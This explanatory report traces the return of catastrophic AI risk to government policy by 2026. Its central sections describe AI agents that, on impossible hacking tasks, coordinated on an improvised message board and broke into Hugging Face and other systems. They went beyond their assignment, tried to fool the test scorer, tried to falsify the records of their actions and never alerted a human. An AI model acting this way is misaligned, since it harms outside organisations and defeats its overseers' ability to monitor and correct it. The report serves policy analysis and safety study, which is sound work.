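# The renewed debate on catastrophic AI risk, and why governments took it up again

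## What catastrophic AI risk means, and how governments turned away from it by 2025

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause, or help people cause, an event with mass casualties or damage on a national scale. Governments took up the subject at international summits in 2023, but by early 2025 most had set it aside to pursue growth and competition. On 4 October 2026, President Donald Trump appointed Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new federal task force on AI. This report examines why the subject returned in under two years, and why an intelligence chief was put in charge of it.

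Trump named the task force the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump gave the group the job of keeping America in the lead, which does little to revive the summits. A month earlier, Clayton had told CNBC that AI was a "national security issue", and he had argued against a pause because other countries would carry on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The group should also report within 120 days on the dangers and opportunities of AI, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*.

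Under an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, US agencies use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general wherever the law allows. Researchers and companies use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI that exceeds human ability in most fields.

### The basic terms

Laws on catastrophic risk set the threshold at different levels of death or damage. Existential risk is the most extreme kind, the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future. An engineered epidemic that killed a hundred thousand people would be catastrophic but not existential. Much of the 2025 dispute depended on this distinction, because many officials who dismissed the risk of extinction kept funding tests for lesser catastrophes.

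Either outcome could come about in two main ways. Misuse means that people use an AI system to do serious harm, as when a small group with no training in biology gets help from a chatbot to make a dangerous virus. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably correct or stop. For example, a company that intends no harm might set a system to finish a long software job, and the system might disable the monitoring that slows it down and copy itself to machines the company cannot reach. The two risks need different defences, because keeping a model away from criminals helps considerably against misuse but does not prevent failures that begin with a lawful operator.

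A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. It might search files, write a program, run it and fix it, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model, so security officials worry about their theft. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights and cannot take them back. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. This could lead to loss of control because each round could leave people less time to check what the last one produced.

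### The first wave, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022 and a stronger model within four months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. The signatories worried about loss of control, and asked whether humanity should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete, and replace us" (quoted in MacCarthy, 2025, *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*). In May hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

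Governments responded that autumn. The G7, the group of large industrial democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which covered tests for biological threats and for models that might replicate themselves (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). President Joe Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI on 30 October. Days later the British government gathered ministers and company heads at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) counts the first AI safety institutes, British and American, among the meeting's concrete results. Their job was to test models, do research and advise those with the power to regulate, which the institutes themselves lacked. The summit also commissioned a scientific report on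 the risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The declaration covered both routes. According to MacCarthy, its signatories used the word "catastrophic" and pointed to "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue what its makers want.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union pledged to create their own institutes and link them in a network. China attended but did not join the pledge, though two Chinese companies joined Western ones in promising measures to identify, prevent and disclose risks. According to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the Seoul commitments also included risk thresholds, which are levels of danger that a company sets in advance and checks its models against. By the end of the year, the British and American institutes had jointly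 tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, with the companies' consent.

The whole system was vulnerable because it depended on consent. It relied on declarations, company promises and a presidential order, and a new government could drop nearly all of it without a legislature's approval.

### The veto in California

A statute would have been harder to undo, and California nearly enacted one. State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have had to be able to switch such models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the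 bill on 29 September 2024.

Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, arguing that size is a poor guide to danger. A smaller, specialised model might be just as harmful, he said, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security", while a large model would face strict standards even in its most basic uses. He also feared that the bill would hold back innovation in California, which he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

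Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and he allowed that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he first wanted evidence about how AI systems were developing, and he named the US AI Safety Institute as one of the bodies working on it. Eight months later, the Trump administration renamed the institute and changed its mission.

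### Washington and Paris

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (The White House, 2025). Three days later he signed a new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for three purposes, one of which was national security. He told senior officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new policy.

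The third summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February. France had renamed it the AI Action Summit and widened the programme to include work, culture, innovation and the public interest. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France and promised simpler European rules, saying that "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, added €50 billion of public money, and companies promised another €150 billion over five years, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025).

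Safety had little place in the Paris summit's programme. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended as a member of the AI safety community and shared its disappointment, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participants hastily arranged their own sessions on security threats in hotels around the city. The organisers put discussion of Bengio's finished report in a back room. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction".

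In the speech that people remember, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He made two arguments against regulation, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). The first was that too many rules "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and the second was that restrictions would favour established companies and squeeze out start-ups. He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. His most widely repeated line, which The Spectator's *Read* put at the head of its report, was that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Fewer people repeated his qualification, which The Daily Signal recorded, that not all safety concerns "go out the window".

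Sixty parties signed the closing statement. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. American negotiators had objected to any mention of existential risk, environmental harm or a role for the United Nations, and observers in Paris suspected that they also disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. The British government complained that the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", a position closer to that of the summit's critics than to Vance's.

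### Two institutes under new names

Three days after the Paris summit, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute would keep researching how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office. The institute would no longer cover bias or freedom of speech, although it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. Kyle presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", and insisted that the institute's work "won't change".

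Loss of control also remained a concern, though the announcement did not mention it. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited Bengio's report for the possibility of danger "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of such risks and that the country must not ignore them. He also told the institute to lead in testing models from any source, open or closed.

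The United States followed on 3 June 2025, when the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). It remained part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Lutnick's tone was harsher than Kyle's. He said "censorship and regulations" had for too long been used "under the guise of national security". The department told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also assess rival countries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

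Both governments kept testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. They differed over loss of control, which Kyle named as a subject for the future and Lutnick left off his list. But Lutnick introduced his list with "such as", so CAISI was still free to take up loss of control.

### Why officials turned

American officials stressed competition with China more than any other reason for the shift. Their case was strengthened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that set off a record loss in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. One influential Trump donor called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". European leaders feared having no AI industry worth regulating. Kraus traces the French turn to the rise of Mistral, a start-up that a former French digital minister, Cédric O, had helped to found. O warned in 2023 that the costs of complying with the EU's AI Act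 "could kill Mistral". Late that year France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models that France itself had proposed eighteen months earlier.

The retreat began before Trump's election in November 2024, so the election explains only part of it. France had changed course a year earlier, and Newsom signed his veto five weeks before the vote. Commercial hopes and lobbying were already influencing governments in several capitals, and AI products had begun to earn serious money. OpenAI claimed by mid-2025 to have passed $10 billion in annual recurring revenue. Trump's administration did spread the retreat, and in June 2025 the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety".

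Doubts about the evidence varied. Newsom thought regulators did not yet know which systems were dangerous, while Bouverot doubted the extreme risks altogether. Some Republicans also suspected that "AI safety" was a cover for left-wing social policy, and Senator Ted Cruz accused a non-profit of pushing safety standards in line with "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". People had contributed to this suspicion by using the term for misinformation and bias as well as for engineered viruses.

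The retreat was only partial. American states kept passing AI laws, several institutes continued their joint testing, and Britain and China held their first dialogue on AI.

### Failure or correction

Those who had hoped for the most from Bletchley saw Paris as a failure. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, called the omission of catastrophic risk from the Paris statement "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity". Transformer describes the critics' argument as one about collective action: each country gains by racing, but all of them lose if the race ends badly, so only an agreement between them can help, and there was little time to reach one. Estimates of the time left relied on forecasts from AI companies. Amodei expected human-level AI by 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Demis Hassabis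 of Google DeepMind thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, could arrive within five years.

These men run companies that raise money on such expectations, so in early 2025 their word was weak evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, argued that governments did not have to accept the forecasts as a proven roadmap, but that it would be reckless to ignore the chance that the companies would do what they said, given how much investors were staking on it.

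MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, welcomed the same events. In his account, politicians in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse fears from science fiction but afraid to dismiss them, so they used the vague phrase "AI safety". He thought the phrase drew attention to extinction and away from dangers that researchers could examine in a given model: help for amateurs with chemical or biological weapons, disinformation, and new means of cyberattack. The institutes had already been testing for such dangers, and the British institute's new name reflected that work. He even regretted that Washington and London had not signed the Paris statement, because their signatures would have confirmed that existential risk was no longer as high a priority.

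The British record only partly fits this reading. It supports MacCarthy on continuity, since Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. But MacCarthy wanted to drop the speculation about control and keep the work on bias, which he regarded as a real risk. Kyle did nearly the opposite, and his letter on risks from the models themselves has the same date as MacCarthy's article.

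Opinion on CAISI split as well. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw it as the old institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a deeper change of priorities, from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. Lutnick's remit supports both views, since it kept the weapons and cyber tests but added a duty to fight foreign regulation. The AI Now Institute (2025) had a different concern, objecting to the British institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. It saw the government turning towards the military use of frontier AI even though these systems had security flaws.

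Hardly anyone wanted to stop testing AI for weapons and cyberattack risks, but people disagreed about loss of control and whether governments should prepare for a danger that no test had yet demonstrated. MacCarthy thought such preparation distracted from real harms. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought waiting for proof might mean waiting too long. Still, he proposed giving up on reviving Bletchley's aims at the next summit and pursuing them through narrower channels, with security experts and a focus on the most advanced models, which Vance's administration might find easier to accept. He added that a major security incident with a powerful future model could make governments care again. When Clayton took up his post in October 2026, AI systems had already broken into outside computer networks, as ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reported.

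## What AI systems did in 2026 that revived the concern

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model that it had decided not to offer to the general public. The company called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting weaknesses in existing software. It also published a 244-page model card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model that customers could not buy.

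Anthropic restricted the model to give defenders time, because a tool that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as the people who repair it, and the advantage goes to whoever has it first. It formed a consortium, Project Glasswing, to harden existing code, and gave access to a short list of organisations. AWS, Amazon's cloud business and a member of the consortium, reported in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that companies on which the internet depends had priority, along with the maintainers of widely used open-source software. Anthropic hoped to offer models of this class widely one day. In a statement quoted by Willison, a software developer and blogger, it said that it first needed safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would test these on a less risky model. Willison found the risks credible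 and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

The White House responded to the announcement, and Anthropic has kept access limited since. It added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing and offered the later Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### What the British institute measured

Anthropic stood to gain from claiming that its model was too powerful to sell, because the claim also advertised the company. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided an outside check by giving the model, Mythos Preview, short exercises in which it had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

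These exercises test one skill at a time, but an attack on a company requires dozens of linked steps across many machines. To test whether models can carry out such an attack, AISI built an exercise called The Last Ones on a simulated corporate network. The attacker has to complete 32 steps, starting with a survey of the network and ending with control of all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, per attempt.

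Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model and only two months older, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the gap between three and six could be partly luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. GPT-5.5's score may matter more for policy, because Anthropic could withhold its own model, but a competitor had matched that model's April result by May.

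AISI made the attacker's job easier by giving the models access to the network from the start, having nobody defend it, and not penalizing them for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview, once it had access, could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own. AISI said it could not tell how the model would fare against well-defended ones.

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Software engineering results from METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, imply a doubling every 4.2 months. AISI is cautious about its own figures because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight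 hours or more, and it has timed few people on them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test can no longer measure its limit.

In September OpenAI classed its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as "Critical", the top cyber level in its own risk framework. It had already written in August that models of the Astra class "may have cyber-critical capabilities".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

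In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company without being told to, whereas people had told the models in AISI's simulations to attack.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to the police, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

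Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report, with a summary in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three outside researchers, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no fee, but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, agreed a list of seven questions with them, and had the right to remove non-public information. The researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

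The incident began with a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI uses it to find out how dangerous a model could be, so the company had turned off the protections it applies to its public products. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, many with enough budget to run for days. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

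On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages on this improvised board. Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way on 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents then established on the board took part. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Agents took on roles, and some assigned work to others.

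About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Sol's involvement makes it harder to treat the incident as a quirk of one experimental model, although Sol's agents played a much smaller part.

The damage at Hugging Face was serious but limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and gained complete control of at least one. They also took credentials and some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, work that would take a machine most of a weekend and a person far longer. 24/7 Wall St.'s *How three OpenAI agent collectives formed and fell over three months* (2026)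 reported that the company had to wipe and rebuild a core cluster of linked computers. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

AISI had left open whether AI agents could attack anything better protected than its simulations. Hugging Face was a real company with its own security staff, and the agents got far into its systems before it shut them out. However, hundreds of agents took part and shared what they learned, so the incident provides little evidence of what a single agent could do.

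The attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all eleven that the investigators later identified as the main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect an outside process because the agents had not discussed running out of budget. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July.

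### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out from the company's own technical report.

The behaviour began in May, when OpenAI was training new research models. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from documents it could not open. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, and the agent kept looking for a workaround. Four days later another agent needed a missing file and left a note asking other agents for it. Notes like this grew into a first message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet when it should not have.

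On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and replaced the service, which also erased the board. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered.

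### What the agents were after

The models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts that included it. Most were millions of tokens long. No one could read them all in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators found that Sol made errors and tended to side with the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their figures on motive therefore deserve less confidence than their counts of agents and messages.

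Their main finding was that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the test. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag, or answer, for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject a flag unless the agent had obtained it by the intended route. They broke into Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never turned that check on, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their flags without the attack.

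Earlier accounts described a simpler kind of cheating. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August summary also calls the search for solutions a primary driver, though it agrees that most agents already had their flags. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited information about the scorer, or access to it, in their reasoning, and 89 cited solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records of attempts were the main motive for about 30%.

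The agents had their answers within hours but continued the attack for days because they could not be sure how the scorer would treat them. Of the 100 agents sampled, 66 also had a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared computing resources, which would be useful for almost any purpose. Several joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, in case something useful turned up.

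Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, some wrote that it was unethical, and a few refused to take part. One agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, which it considered unwanted contact or manipulation, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But these objections rarely changed what the agents did. One noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

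None of the agents in the transcripts alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. Some agents took their concerns to the message board instead and treated the decision made there as permission.

At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. In the cases they examined, the investigators found that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer. They found only rare, weak signs of intent to deceive people, but warn that they might have missed subtler deception.

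### OpenAI's own cluster and other incidents

OpenAI has confirmed that after Hugging Face, between 13 and 19 July, the agents turned back to its own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the virtual machines for its experiments. This intrusion triggered a security alert on 19 July, and the company's investigation uncovered the whole affair. 24/7 Wall St., summarising a podcast, adds that the cluster held 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys. Wijk and colleagues could not check any of this because the period OpenAI had set for them ended on 13 July.

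On 9 July the agents also took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, an outside cloud service, and later used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. In September, Deutscher (2026) reported another takeover in *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks*, in which the agents again used a shared space to work together on tests.

Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models was Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only to vetted partners. The model's malicious software ran on 15 systems. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents have set up improvised message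 boards.

Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later described incidents involving AISI and Irregular, a firm that tests AI security, as separate from the Hugging Face attack, and said that Astra had played no part in the attack. If so, the problem did not come from a single chain of events at one company.

### AISI's two experiments

Incidents show what can happen but not how often, because nobody counts the tests in which nothing goes wrong. Two AISI experiments give a rough idea of the frequency.

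In the first, it gave agents internet access in 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, or about 8%. The agents had internet access from the start, so a leak in the test environment cannot explain these results. But the count does not show how serious the actions were, and 10 runs are too few for a precise rate.

The second experiment was fully simulated, so no real system was at risk. AISI recorded how often a model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that OpenAI's cyber filters were off for Astra. The results therefore describe the model alone, not the product customers use.

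Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's. Astra may be more inclined to go beyond its instructions, or it may be better at finishing the attacks it begins. A count of completed attacks cannot distinguish between these explanations, but either tendency would make an unsupervised agent more dangerous.

### Loss of control or careless testing

OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" and evidence that loss of control is possible with today's models. A less alarming interpretation is that the company needs better test management and better training, and that the incident is weak evidence that AI could escape human control. OpenAI built agents for hacking, gave many of them tasks that nobody could solve, turned off their protections and overlooked the alarms.

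Much of the evidence fits this second view. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs in the test cannot be attacked in the intended way. Training also played a part. OpenAI found that one training run behind the research model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. It believes that the agents' habit of communicating grew out of training that taught models to work together.

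The missing protections also mattered. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT product, the tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculated that its existing monitoring, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both results come from OpenAI and support its interest in showing that its products are safe.

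Careless testing explains how the incident began better than it explains how far it went. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to cheat, but most people given one would not break into another company. The agents carried on after writing that they had no authority to do so. When OpenAI restarted the tests, they resumed within a day, even though OpenAI had erased their message board and closed the routes it knew of. Some also gave up the chance to complete their own tasks to help the group, so they were no longer pursuing the goal OpenAI had assigned.

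Faulty training does not count wholly against the more alarming view either. AI systems sometimes earn a reward in ways their makers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI itself points to an example from a decade ago, in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. People who worry about loss of control have long expected that a developer would reward the wrong behaviour without noticing and discover it only after a more capable system had acted on it, which is roughly what OpenAI describes in its account of its training run.

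Still, the incident falls short of the loss of control that most concerns them. The agents' aims stayed close to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive. And once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the tests and lock away the research model. For nearly two weeks before that, it could not correct the agents because it did not know what they were doing. A more capable system might leave a developer less time to notice a problem.

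The evidence so far indicates that AI agents can now do serious, unintended harm to outsiders, and that ordinary mistakes by a developer are enough to cause it. The evidence does not establish that better-run tests would fail in the same way.

Repeating the tests under different conditions could supply some of the missing evidence. If agents stopped attacking outside systems when every task had a solution, the impossible tasks would look like the main cause. If the attacks continued, the cause would lie in the models themselves. Outside researchers could also check OpenAI's claim of a hundredfold reduction, and count attempted attacks as well as completed ones. OpenAI is now training its agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from other agents, so later models would provide another test. A steady fall in unsanctioned attacks with the protections off would support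 the view that bad training caused them and that developers can fix it.

Other questions can't be answered without access to the training itself. According to The Decoder, METR said after the incident that a full inquiry should establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause. It should also establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The August investigation covered none of this, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave it out. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

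## Company insiders, public opinion and Congress

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about the pace of their own work, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). By early September, nearly 1,400 had signed, according to Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

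The signatories of the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of its other co-founders, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. The chief scientist of Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind also signed. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

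The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need more time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

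The employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but much of the coverage missed this. Gold (2026) wrote for CNN, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development, and Scripps News described the letter as a call for regulation. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saw the narrow request as a strength because people could sign it even if they disagreed about whether it was time to slow down or how bad the worst outcome might be.

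The letter's breadth also makes the number of signatures harder to interpret. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented on the letter's website that the world was in a "deadly race" and needed to slow it down. In a comment reported by The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google said deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would stay limited in scope. The letter is good evidence that many senior staff want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they would use it.

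OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, although its chief AI scientist had signed. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), more than 100 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, signed another open letter in late August about preparing the world for superintelligence.

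### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September the argument reached a mass audience when Jacob Coxon, a fairly junior 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that his post had more than 115 million views by the following evening.

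Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", but that executives and senior researchers used milder words with the press. He said many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but thought nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to develop advanced AI first.

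His proposals received less attention. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* printed most of the thread, in which he called himself optimistic about coordination and said that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more viable. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He also objected to private companies making such a choice for everyone else. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, but did not call it fake.

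Coxon gave up money to say this, because Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares and he left after four. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He said he was leaving the industry altogether, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. His sacrifice is a reason to think him sincere and counts against the charge that such warnings are marketing, but it does not make his forecast more accurate. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

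The thread mostly reported what other people believed, so it mattered that some of them confirmed it while still employed. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. (Scripps News wrongly reported this as under 10%.) He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In a second post, he said he thought the risk from present models was low. He feared superintelligence that might arise from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. When reporters asked the company for comment, it referred them to this second post.

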